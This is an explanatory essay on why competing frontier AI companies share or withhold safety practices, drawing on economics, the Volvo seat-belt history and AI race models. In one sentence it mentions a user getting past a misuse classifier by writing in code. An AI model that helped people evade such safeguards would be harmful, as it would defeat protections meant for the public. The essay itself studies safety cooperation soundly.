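# Sharing Safety Practices Between Competing AI Companies

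## What does it mean to treat a safety practice as a shared good?

A few frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks for users. These companies compete for customers, researchers and the technical lead. Each also learns, at some expense, how such models go wrong and what to do about it, and much of that knowledge would be just as useful to a competitor. Sharing safety practices means giving that knowledge to a rival, a group of companies, a government or the public.

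The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train large models. Microsoft and Amazon have their own models, but they matter at least as much as investors and suppliers of computing power, Microsoft to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns a stake in it.

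### Six kinds of practice

A safety practice is a repeatable method for finding, reducing or responding to the risks of an AI system. An engineer's hunch that a model is behaving oddly doesn't count until someone writes a procedure that a stranger could use to find the same behavior.

Suppose a developer wants to reduce the risk that its model helps somebody make a biological weapon. It first runs a dangerous-capability test, in which specialists give the model a few hundred laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. (The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, calls such tests frontier capability assessments, and also uses the term for tests of cyberattacks and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.) If the model does well, the developer needs a misuse safeguard, such as a classifier, which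 is a smaller model that reads each question and answer and blocks those that bear on making a pathogen. Some will get through, so the developer also needs a monitoring routine, in which software flags accounts that keep rephrasing blocked questions and a member of staff reads the conversations.

All this is useless if a thief copies the model and runs it without the classifier, so developers also need security measures, such as a rule that nobody can export the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) unless two colleagues approve. When something fails anyway, staff write an incident report describing what happened (for example, a user got past the classifier by writing in code), how long they took to notice, and what they changed. The safety framework is the published policy that connects these practices by stating which dangerous capabilities the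 developer tests for and which safeguards a bad result triggers.

### Private, club and public goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people out. A sandwich is both, so it is a private good. A lighthouse is a public good because any number of ships can steer by it and the keeper can't hide the beam from those that haven't paid. Subscription television is a club good because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest, but the broadcaster can lock out non-subscribers.

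Knowledge of a safety practice is non-rival, meaning that one company's use of it doesn't leave less for others. If Anthropic explains its biology test to Google, Anthropic can still run the test as well as before. It may lose the advantage of being the only company with a good test, and that can be a real commercial loss.

Applying the knowledge, however, takes up experts' time and computing capacity. A biologist who spends Tuesday grading answers for Google cannot also grade for Anthropic that day, and there are few such biologists. Chips running a classifier cannot serve customers at the same time. If the classifier adds 5 percent to the computing cost of each answer, every company that adopts it bears that cost, even if the design was free. So a single practice usually has parts of all three kinds, roughly as follows.

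| Practice | Private: each company supplies its own | Club: useful to members, best kept from outsiders | Public: anyone can use it once it is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Biologists' hours, computing time | The questions and the answer key | The method of testing and grading |
| Misuse safeguard | Computing power for every conversation | Known ways around the classifier | The classifier's general design |
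| Monitoring routine | Reviewers' time | The signs that mark an account as suspicious | Advice on what to record and how often to look |
| Security measure | Hardware and security staff | Weaknesses found, thefts attempted | The two-approval rule |
| Incident report | Investigators' time | The full technical account | A summary with the lesson |
| Safety framework | The work of carrying it out | Details of the tests behind each threshold | The text of the policy |

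The middle column exists for two reasons. The first is the information hazard, the risk that true information reaches someone who can do harm with it. The second is that test questions can become less useful once they are public. Questions published online tend to end up in the training data for developers' next models, and after that a high score may only mean that the model has seen the answers. The questions are therefore non-rival among a handful of careful users but become closer to rival when everybody has them.

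### Degrees of sharing

A company cannot change the fact that one user's use of knowledge leaves no less for others, but it can decide whom to exclude, within limits, since staff change employers. With the biology classifier, for example, a developer could choose among several options between fully open and fully closed.

A company that has built a safety classifier can keep it secret, which in economic terms makes it a club good with one member. The company can also describe the design to one rival under a confidentiality agreement, or share it within a club such as an industry body, where every member gets the same material and promises not to pass it on. It can give the design to a government agency, though this option is hard to rank from narrow to wide sharing, because an agency may see more than any competitor ever will and pass none of it along. Finally, the company can publish a paper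 or release the trained classifier with the code to run it.

A developer that reads a paper about a safety classifier still has to collect training examples, train its own version, and find out by trial why it blocks so many legitimate questions from biology students. Releasing the classifier itself spares other developers most of that work. Material shared with a wide audience is often less detailed, and two engineers from rival companies can cover more in an hour's conversation than either employer would publish. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a developer that keeps a practice secret now can still publish it later.

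### Sharing, standards and restraint

"Cooperation on safety" can refer to three separate acts. One is sharing knowledge, which OpenAI would be doing if it told Google how it tests a model's knowledge of virology. Google could adopt the test, improve it or ignore it, and each company would still decide alone what to sell and when.

If two companies agree to run the same test and treat the same score as a warning, they have set a common standard. Their results become comparable, which helps customers and regulators, but both companies give up some freedom to do things differently, and if they choose the wrong score, both will make the same mistake. A common standard doesn't require much sharing, because a company can meet it without disclosing its methods.

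Suppose finally that they agree not to release any model that scores above the mark until adequate safeguards exist. This is coordinated restraint, and it keeps a product from buyers who would have paid for it. A cartel does the same for worse reasons, which is why the difference matters so much in competition law. A company that decides on its own to hold back a model is also showing restraint, but without any agreement with others.

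### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo is the usual example of a company that gave safety knowledge away. Before Volvo improved the seat belt, Ford and Chrysler offered lap belts as an option on some 1956 models, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a review for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Lap belts let the head and chest swing forward, and the diagonal belts of the time buckled at the ribs, where the buckle could injure the organs behind them. In 1958 Nils Bohlin, an engineer Volvo had hired from the aircraft maker Saab, applied for a patent on a belt that crossed both chest and hips, was anchored low beside the seat and fastened with one hand. A three-point belt already existed, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office was unsure whether Bohlin's was new, according to its own account, *Life-saving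 invention*.

Volvo made the three-point seatbelt standard in its Nordic cars in 1959, and says it immediately opened the patent to all car makers. Hagerty, in *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*, describes an "open patent", meaning that Volvo took credit for the design but did not pursue royalties. A patent makes non-rival knowledge legally excludable, but Volvo chose not to exclude other car makers.

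Sweden adopted seat belts quickly. By 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars there had them, according to the German patent office (DPMA, in *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*). The free design spread more slowly elsewhere. Volvo brought it to the United States in 1963, and the next makers that Kahane lists as fitting it there are Volkswagen and, apparently, Audi, BMW and Mercedes, all in 1968. American manufacturers chose a lap belt with a separate shoulder belt, and only 15 to 25 percent of people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt. A federal rule in force from September 1973 required the one-piece belt, or automatic protection such as an air bag, in the front seats of new cars. No rule required the one-piece belt in back seats until December 1989. Over 90 percent of new 1987 models still had only lap belts in the outer rear seats, 28 years after Volvo's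 first three-point belts.

Royalties can't have been the obstacle, because the patent was open. Volvo reports that its own customers were sceptical at first, so a maker that fitted the belt was paying for hardware that many buyers didn't want. Bohlin's design also lacked the locking retractor, the reel that lets a belt move with the driver and grips in a crash. Kahane gives the retractor most of the credit for public acceptance. The patent covered the geometry Bohlin had worked out, but engineers still had to tune the retractor so that it locked neither too often nor too seldom.

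In the early 1960s the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body, also issued recommended practices for lap belts and their anchorages, which later became the starting point for the federal standards. Kahane records no agreement among car makers not to sell cars without belts. State laws restricted those sales instead. Wisconsin required front lap belts in new cars in 1961, and by 1964 about half the states had laws on belts or anchorages.

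Getting people to wear the belts took longer still. In 1983, when no American state required drivers to wear them, 14 percent did, according to NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress* (1996). The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found that advertising had achieved little. A technical fix worked better for a while. Cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the front belts were fastened, and in one six-area study 59 percent of their drivers wore belts, compared with 28 percent of those in 1973 cars with only a buzzer and a light. But many owners disconnected the device, and Congress soon barred NHTSA from requiring it.

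Laws requiring people to wear seat belts increased their use, at least where police enforced them. In Britain, use rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent when belts became compulsory in January 1983, according to Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991). Germany made them compulsory in 1976, but according to DPMA, use was only around 60 percent until August 1984, when a fine of 40 marks pushed it above 90 percent. The American rise is harder to attribute to any one cause because it took decades and laws were combined with enforcement campaigns and publicity. Use was 68 percent by the end of 1995, when nearly every state had a law, and 91.3 percent in the survey for NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026).

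The car makers helped bring about those American laws, which offered them a way to avoid a federal requirement. A 1984 rule required them to phase in automatic protection, such as air bags, but the requirement could lapse if state belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by April 1989. The industry set up an organisation called Traffic Safety Now to lobby states for belt laws, as the Transportation Research Board recounts. The laws it won fell short of the threshold, so drivers ended up with both belt laws and air bags.

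Opening the patent probably removed one cost and one excuse for not fitting three-point belts, but the law requiring them did more. Volvo, in *A heritage of safety innovations*, credits the waiver with saving more than a million lives. In the United States alone, NHTSA estimates that seat belts of every type saved 329,715 lives between 1960 and 2012, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The belt itself works, and NHTSA puts the cut in a front-seat car occupant's risk of death at 45 percent. But crediting the waiver with all those lives assumes that other makers would never have paid a fee or designed around the patent, even once the law required a three-point belt, which seems unlikely.

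The seat belt was in some ways an easy case. A competitor could buy a Volvo and see how the belt worked, but an AI company can't learn how a rival monitors its users by chatting with the rival's model. The belt's design also changed little. Methods for assessing AI capabilities are changing so fast that the Frontier Model Forum calls its report on them a snapshot, and a company that shares a test may have to share its replacement within the year.

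One further complication from the roads probably carries over. If belts cut a wearer's risk of death by a fraction $E$, and use rises from $u_i$ to $u_f$, deaths among the drivers concerned should fall by

$$F = \frac{E\,(u_f - u_i)}{1 - E\,u_i}$$

With $E$ at 41 percent, a rise in belt use from 20 to 40 percent ought to prevent about 9 percent of deaths. Science Serving Society puts the expected figure at 6.7 percent because careful drivers buckle up first. Unbelted drivers had crash rates about 53 percent higher than belted drivers. On that model, belting the last drivers prevents about 2.4 times as many deaths per driver as belting the first. If AI companies follow the same pattern, the developer that is quickest to adopt a rival's biology test already had a decent one, and a count of adopters will overstate the gain until the reluctant developers join.

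## Why would a company give its safety knowledge to a rival?

A developer that neglects safety can hurt its competitors as well as the public. Customers and legislators may not distinguish between AI companies, so an accident at one can reduce sales and lead to tighter regulation for all of them. That gives each company a selfish reason to make its rivals safer, though its strength depends on factors that nobody has measured well for AI.

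### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company has a monitoring routine that would cut a rival's chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points a year. The accident would cost the rival US$10 billion in lost sales, repairs and legal claims. It would also cost the first company 30 percent of that sum, or $3 billion, through lost trust in AI products and tighter rules for everyone. People outside both companies would suffer $50 billion of harm.

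Sharing the routine therefore saves the company that shares it an average of 0.02 × 0.3 × 10 billion = 60 million a year. The company must weigh this saving against the advantage it loses when its rival becomes equally good at monitoring. If being the only company with the routine brings in 40 million a year in extra profit, it should share. If the extra profit is 100 million a year, a company that cares only about profit will keep the routine to itself.

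Everybody together gains 0.02 × (10 + 3 + 50) billion, or 1.26 billion a year, and the sharer receives less than 5 percent of that. It will withhold the routine whenever the lost advantage is worth between 60 million and 1.26 billion, even though sharing would do more good than harm. (If anything this understates the problem, because much of the profit that the sharer loses goes to the rival or to customers and isn't a loss to society.)

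The rival would save 200 million a year, so it could offer to pay. In principle, the two companies can make a deal as long as the lost advantage is below 260 million, but the rival can't judge a monitoring routine without seeing it, and once it has seen it, it has less reason to pay. The outsiders would gain a billion a year but take no part in the negotiation.

Courts could give the rival a reason to consider harm to outsiders by making it compensate them. If it had to compensate them in full, the safety routine would save it 1.2 billion a year instead of 200 million. The rival would then be willing to pay much more for the routine, but the sharing company would have little more reason to give it away. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names liability law, market forces and regulation as the usual reasons for companies to make safe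 products, and argues that all three seem weaker in AI than elsewhere.

If some customers switch to the sharer after the accident, the general loss of trust still costs it 3 billion, but it gains 4 billion from the customers who leave the rival. Its net gain is 1 billion, or 10 percent of the rival's loss. Preventing the accident now costs the sharer 0.02 × 0.1 × 10 billion = 20 million a year, plus any advantage it loses by sharing. The sharer therefore no longer has a selfish reason to share, although sharing would still save everyone together 1.18 billion.

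A common argument for sharing is that an AI incident benefits no organisation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, makes this argument and identifies "areas of mutual interest", such as carefully defined risk thresholds, that developers might share widely out of self-interest. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. The argument holds only if competitors lose more from the damage to trust in the whole industry than they gain by picking up customers.

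A company may well share what it knows about preventing rare accidents, because an accident at a rival could damage its own reputation too. A customer whose chatbot gets a calculation wrong can try the same calculation on a competitor's, but can't compare the risk of a rare disaster this way, since a model with a clean record may just have been lucky. Askell and colleagues expect most buyers to know little about how safe a complex AI system is. Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island and chemical makers after Bhopal also found that the public blamed the whole industry, not just one company. But some safety practices have effects that customers notice every day, such as how often a classifier blocks harmless questions. Companies have less reason to share these practices, because customers can easily switch to a rival. Better public information about safety would therefore give each company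 more reason to be safe itself and less reason to help its rivals.

### The general condition

Let $\Delta p$ be the fall in the rival's yearly accident risk, $L$ the rival's loss from an accident, and $s$ the sharer's own net loss as a fraction of $L$, which is negative if it gains more from switching customers than it loses in trust. Let $A$ be the yearly value of the advantage it gives up, including the staff time that sharing takes. A company that looks only at profit shares if

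$$\Delta p \, s \, L > A$$

With $E$ for the harm to outsiders, sharing is worthwhile for everyone together if

$$\Delta p \,\left[(1+s)L + E\right] > A$$

The first condition leaves out the harm to outsiders and counts the rival's own loss only to the extent that it spills over to the company. The company therefore shares too little whenever $A$ falls between the left-hand sides of the two conditions. The model omits information hazards, which add to the risk for outsiders, so a company that ignores outsiders could also share too much.

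With $n$ rivals, the sharer adds up the spillovers it avoids:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta p_i \, s_i \, L_i > A_n$$

With four rivals like the one in the first example, sharing would be worth 240 million a year to the sharer. Each accident would also hurt the three other rivals, so the total gain would be 5.76 billion, and the sharer's portion would fall slightly, to about 4 percent. The lost advantage $A_n$ probably grows more slowly than the number of recipients, because much of the value of being the only company with a practice disappears as soon as one close competitor has it. So publishing to everyone can be worthwhile even when telling a single rival isn't. But a rival adds almost nothing to the sum if it already has a similar routine or won't use the shared one.

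### Who pays for a common good?

Some shared practices don't exist yet, and somebody has to pay to develop them. Suppose a common library of biology test questions would cost 30 million to build and be worth 100 million in total to five developers. The largest developer has the most to lose from a scandal, so it gets 40 million of that value, and each of the others gets 15 million. The largest will build the library even if it has to pay the full cost, since it still comes out 10 million ahead. None of the others would build it alone, but once it exists, each gets its 15 million of value without paying.

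The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this. A member that receives a fraction $F$ of the group's gain $V$ has reason to supply the good alone if $FV$ exceeds the cost $C$. Smaller members then free-ride, which Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

The largest member also stops spending too early. If another 20 million spent on chemistry questions would add 40 million to the group's gain, the five ought to spend it. But the largest member would get only 16 million of that gain, so it won't spend the 20 million itself.

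Five equal developers would do worse still. Each would get 20 million from the original library, less than it costs, so none would build it alone. Two of them could split the bill and gain 5 million each, while the other three gained 20 million each for doing nothing. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup like this has its own collective-action problem, and that its members can't punish the free-riders by refusing to go ahead without harming themselves. (The race model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* treats the speed of development as a problem of the same kind.)

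Olson says either of two conditions can make collective action possible. One is a small number of members, because each then gets a noticeable part of the benefit and can bargain with the rest. The other is "selective incentives", his term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Associations of doctors and lawyers, for example, offer their members publications, referrals and insurance. An AI industry body could give the answer key only to developers that had submitted questions, which would turn a public good into a club good.

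Frontier developers are few, so on Olson's theory they should find it easier to cooperate than farmers or taxpayers do. The same reasoning applies to fixing prices. But the company with the largest stake in public trust may also be the technical leader, in which case it has the most to gain from a safer industry and the most to lose by helping its competitors catch up. AI companies are also in the position of both groups that Olson distinguished in 1965: lobbying groups, which usually welcome new members because the benefits don't run out, and sellers in a market, who would like their competitors to leave.

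### Trading know-how with competitors

A rival may also have useful knowledge to give in return. Minimills are steel plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces, and by the 1980s many of the roughly 40 American producers competed directly. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), Eric von Hippel of MIT describes how they shared technical knowledge, based mostly on telephone interviews with managers at the four largest producers and six others chosen at random. Staff at all ten said they traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some companies had even trained a competitor's workers for free.

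Typically, an engineer with a problem phoned someone he had met at a conference. That person helped if the information was useful but not vital to his own company, and if the caller seemed likely to know something worth having later. Nobody kept a tally of favors, but managers were clear that they expected something in return. Chaparral, one of the largest producers, closed its plant to competitors that wouldn't open theirs. Von Hippel couldn't check what people told him about trades, though he found their accounts detailed and very similar.

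To explain the pattern, he compared two kinds of profit. Let $R$ be the profit a company makes from a piece of know-how when its trading partner has it too, and $\Delta R$ the extra profit it makes when the partner doesn't. Suppose two companies each start with one piece of know-how that the other lacks. The first company's profits are as follows.

| | The other company trades | The other company withholds |
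|---|---|---|
| **This company trades** | $2R$ | $R$ |
| **This company withholds** | $2R + \Delta R$ | $R + \Delta R$ |

With $R$ at 10 and $\Delta R$ at 4, two companies that trade get 20 each and two that withhold get 14 each, but a company that takes and gives nothing back gets 24. A single encounter is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by withholding whatever the other does. Over many encounters, cooperation does better provided that $R$ is larger than $\Delta R$. If one refusal ends the relationship for good, a company that withholds gains $\Delta R$ once and loses $R - \Delta R$ in every later round. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least $\Delta R / R$, or 40 percent with these numbers.

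Companies stop trading knowledge when being the only one to have it becomes too valuable. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped when an important government contract was coming up and started again after the award. A competent rival could have worked out the same things for itself eventually, but not in the short time before a bid. An AI developer might likewise refuse to discuss its safeguards in the month before a release and be quite open about them afterwards.

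Trading also breaks down when one side expects nothing in return. Interviewees directed von Hippel to Quanex, a Houston company that didn't trade. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the minimills and that its real competitors were makers of specialty steel, among whom secrecy was normal.

Engineers and their employers don't always agree on how much a secret is worth. One minimill earned an extra 140 dollars a ton because it alone could roll a particular shape. It lost that premium when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

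A company that shares safety knowledge can also benefit from its partner becoming safer, a benefit mostly absent from steelmaking. If the partner's greater safety is worth $S$ to the helper ($\Delta p\,s\,L$ in the earlier notation), repeated trading is worthwhile when $R + S$ exceeds $\Delta R$. If $S$ alone exceeds $\Delta R$, helping is worthwhile even if the partner gives nothing in return, as in the first worked example. If customers would switch to the helper after an accident, $S$ is negative and the partner has to offer more in return. Von Hippel mentions chemical companies informing each other about the hazards of dioxin as a case where wide sharing may have competitive value.

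### When nobody can check the advice

A minimill could test a competitor's advice by trying it right away. Advice about a classifier for rare kinds of misuse is harder to test, and a year might pass before anyone noticed that the advice was bad. The economist Jeremy Stein modelled this harder case in 2008, assuming that nobody can detect a lie until the conversation is over.

Company A has an idea and can tell company B. If A tells the truth, B has a probability $p$ of finding a further idea that builds on the first. B can then tell A, and the exchange can continue until one of them fails to find a new idea. If A lies or keeps quiet, B can't find the next idea. Each idea lowers the cost of making a product, and each is worth only a fraction $\beta$ of the one before. A fraction $\theta$ of customers would buy from either company, and a company profits from those customers only if its costs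 are lower than the other's.

Suppose A has just had an idea, and call its value 1. If A keeps quiet, it earns that value on all its customers. If A shares, both companies have the same costs and the contested customers yield nothing extra, so A keeps only $1-\theta$. But A can then hope for more ideas, whose expected value shrinks by a factor of $p\beta$ each time. The whole stream is worth

$$(1-\theta)\left(1 + p\beta + (p\beta)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{1-\theta}{1-p\beta}$$

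Sharing is at least as good as silence when its value is 1 or more, which happens when $p\beta \geq \theta$. If $p$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.95 and 10 percent of customers are contested ($\theta = 0.1$), sharing is worth about 1.7 and the conversation continues. If 60 percent are contested, sharing is worth less than 0.8 and A says nothing.

The exchange works only if each idea depends on the previous one. If B were just as likely to have its next idea without A's help, A would lose nothing by misleading B, and neither company could trust what the other told it.

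Stein also asked what happens when B later meets a third company, C. To start a new conversation, B must hand over everything it learned from A in the hope of getting one new idea back. With the first set of numbers, B will do this only if it has six ideas or fewer. Rough ideas can therefore spread to many companies, while well-developed ones stay with the few that worked them out. If the same is true of AI, developers would publish early thoughts about a safeguard but discuss the finished version with very few others.

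Frontier developers sell similar products to many of the same businesses, so $\theta$ is probably high. Conversation would then have to be very productive for this motive alone to sustain it. It might be for some kinds of work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, proposes that developers test each other's models, because joint tests can reveal blind spots that only one company has. A company that learns of a way past a rival's classifier may also get an idea of where to look for the next one.

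### Other motives

A company can publish a test in the hope that regulators or large customers will require it. Rivals would then have to rebuild their procedures around a test the company already passes. This gives the company a good reason to share the test and the passing score, but little reason to share tools that would help others pass. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay that calls itself partly speculative, suggests that a developer expecting stricter rules may hold back its techniques so that it can comply before anyone else. A company could do both by publishing its test and keeping its safeguards secret.

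Recruiting probably explains some publication, since many researchers want credit for their work outside the company. Von Hippel suggests that some engineers also traded know-how partly to make themselves more attractive to competing employers. But recruiting is mainly a reason to publish novel results under researchers' names. It doesn't explain why a company would share a dull but useful logging procedure, or tell a rival something in confidence, where no potential recruit would hear of it.

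Concern for its reputation can lead a company either to share a safety practice or to withhold it. Outsiders can examine a published practice, which makes it more persuasive than an advertisement. But if every rival adopts the practice, the company can no longer present itself as the only safe choice, and *On closed-door AI safety research* lists that as a reason for keeping safety work secret. The essay also cites a 2025 study of self-driving-car companies, in which interviewees believed that private safety knowledge gave their employers a competitive edge. A company that mainly wants to look good would therefore announce a practice but describe it only in outline.

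Sharing may also help an industry argue that it doesn't need a law. The car makers behind Traffic Safety Now similarly aimed to avoid a federal requirement. But a company that contributes nothing escapes the regulation too, so this motive has the same free-rider problem as the library of test questions. It also depends on a credible threat of regulation, so one would expect companies to share very visibly while a bill is pending and to share less once it has failed.

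Finally, people in these companies may simply want to prevent harm. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analyse a kind of worst case in which companies seek only profit. They don't find this assumption plausible and warn that it can be self-fulfilling.

### Telling the motives apart

Several motives could explain most sharing, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Cases that a selfish motive can't easily explain are more informative.

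| Motive | Sharing that fits it | Sharing that it struggles to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding damage from a rival's accident | Safeguards against rare disasters, offered to careless rivals | Help for a rival whose customers would switch to the sharer |
| Reciprocity | Useful but not vital know-how, for partners that can repay | Help for a small developer with nothing to offer |
| Shaping the standard | Tests that the sharer already passes | Tools that make passing cheaper for others |
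| Recruiting | Novel results under researchers' names | Routine procedures, passed on in confidence |
| Reputation | Practices that outsiders can see and praise | Help that the sharer never announces |
| Forestalling regulation | Public schemes while a bill is pending | Sharing that continues after the threat has passed |

Concern for safety would fit everything in the right-hand column. One such case would be weak evidence of that concern, because a company might accept a loss now to earn trust later, or misjudge its own interests. Repeated cases would be better evidence, especially if internal records showed that managers had expected the loss and gone ahead anyway. A company's behavior after its circumstances changed would also be useful evidence, for instance if a partner became a close competitor.

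Statements of policy are weaker evidence. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a prominent member of Anthropic's staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Testing that claim would require examples of publications that did hurt the company. Companies can also change their commitments. In early 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, a change that Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) connects with the race between AI companies. That commitment was to restraint rather than sharing, but a company can lose its lead by keeping either kind.

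Secrecy is just as hard to interpret. A company may withhold a safeguard's weaknesses because criminals could use them, or leave a method unpublished because nobody had time to write it up. According to the essay, ordinary reasons like lack of time probably account for most unpublished safety work. It would be more telling if a company refused to show a method even to a rival it trusted to keep the secret, when the method was ready to hand over and of little use to an attacker.

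Companies' reasons for sharing affect how long they are likely to keep doing it. If they share because they fear that a scandal at one company would hurt them all, they will probably share less once customers can tell careful developers from careless ones. If they share because their managers are worried about the technology, a change of managers could end the sharing.

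## When does competition discourage sharing, and when does it encourage it?

Competition changes what a company gains and loses by helping a rival. It also changes how the rival uses the help, since a developer in a hurry may use a better safeguard to release a riskier model sooner. Most theorists have modelled AI development as a race and few have included sharing, so their results need some adapting before they apply to it.

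### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down. This lost speed is one form of safety tax, which is the money, speed or product performance that a developer gives up by adopting a safety practice.

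The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works. The number $e$ measures enmity, from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, because a rival's AI would have worked with probability $s$ and cost the team $e$. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

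$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. When the spread of ability ($\mu$) and the enmity between teams ($e$) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of $s = 0.5$, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams, but only to 60 percent for five. A wider spread of ability also helps, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. With $\mu$ at 2 and $e$ still at 1, two teams take full precautions.

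Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more about capabilities. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when $\mu$ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

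A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak. When all teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners on safety if the runner-up is close behind. Both situations are less safe than one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

The information in the model is only about who is ahead. Nobody in it can learn a safer method, so its result is not an argument against sharing safety practices. In practice, sharing safety information can also reveal who is ahead, because the results of a dangerous-capability test may show how good an unreleased AI system is. A developer that worries about this can share the test method without the scores.

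Felstead cites the model by Armstrong and colleagues to support collaboration between developers, arguing that collaboration reduces hostility. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest sharing discoveries to build trust, but their model treats enmity as fixed, so it shows only that less enmity would be safer. Whether sharing test methods makes companies less hostile is an empirical question that the model doesn't address.

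### Adding a shared practice to the race

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a shared safety practice, but their model needs only one change to accommodate it. Suppose all teams receive a practice that multiplies the danger of any given shortcut by $m$. With $m$ at 0.8, a team whose precautions used to leave a 50 percent risk now runs a 40 percent risk. The winner's AI works with probability $1 - m(1-s)$, and cutting safety by $\varepsilon$ costs a team only $m\varepsilon/n$. The balance becomes

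$$\frac{e\,[1-m(1-s)]}{\mu} = \frac{m}{n}$$

For two bitter enemies, with $\mu$ and $e$ at 1, the results are as follows.

| Cut in the danger of each shortcut | Precautions the teams choose ($s$) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| One fifth | 0.25 | 60% |
| One third | 0 | 67% |
| One half | 0 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 0 | 25% |

A modest improvement makes matters worse, because shortcuts become less risky and both teams take more of them. Once the teams have dropped all their precautions, they can't take any more shortcuts, so any further improvement reduces the danger. In this example, a practice must remove more than half the danger before it does any good.

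This is an extreme case of risk compensation, which means taking more risks when an activity becomes safer. Drivers wearing seat belts may drive faster, though the extra speed usually cancels only part of the belts' benefit. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app to explore such races, argues that competition makes the problem worse in AI. The app uses a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, in which each developer chooses how much safety to trade for performance. After a safety breakthrough, developers can build the same system with less risk, or a more powerful one that they would previously have considered too risky. Competition can push them to trade away so much safety for performance that the benefit disappears.

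Modeling Cooperation does not expect breakthroughs to increase total risk in practice. That result requires a particular rule for deciding who wins and an improvement that works at every level of performance. The example above assumes such an improvement, so the 60 and 67 percent in the table are best read as a warning about the direction in which competition pushes risk. Much more plausibly, competition would use up only part of the gain.

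The safety gain lasts if developers are already at a performance boundary, where more performance would be prohibitively expensive at any level of safety. Careless companies are the most likely to be there. A company that has limited performance for safety's sake can still increase it, and a small safety improvement may encourage it to do so. Only an improvement large enough to bring developers to the boundary is sure to make such a company's systems safer. If the safety research also leads to more powerful technology, the boundary moves, and developers can again trade some of the safety gain for performance.

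Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar conclusion about states racing for a military technology in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft. In their model, each of two states can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold off, and above 20 percent the leader can wait as well. Making deployment safer can therefore raise the overall risk if it lowers the chance of disaster below one of these thresholds.

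This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they would deploy the dangerous version anyway and making it safer only reduces the risk. If the same is true of companies, a developer does more good by giving a safeguard to a reckless rival than to a careful one, provided the reckless one will use it.

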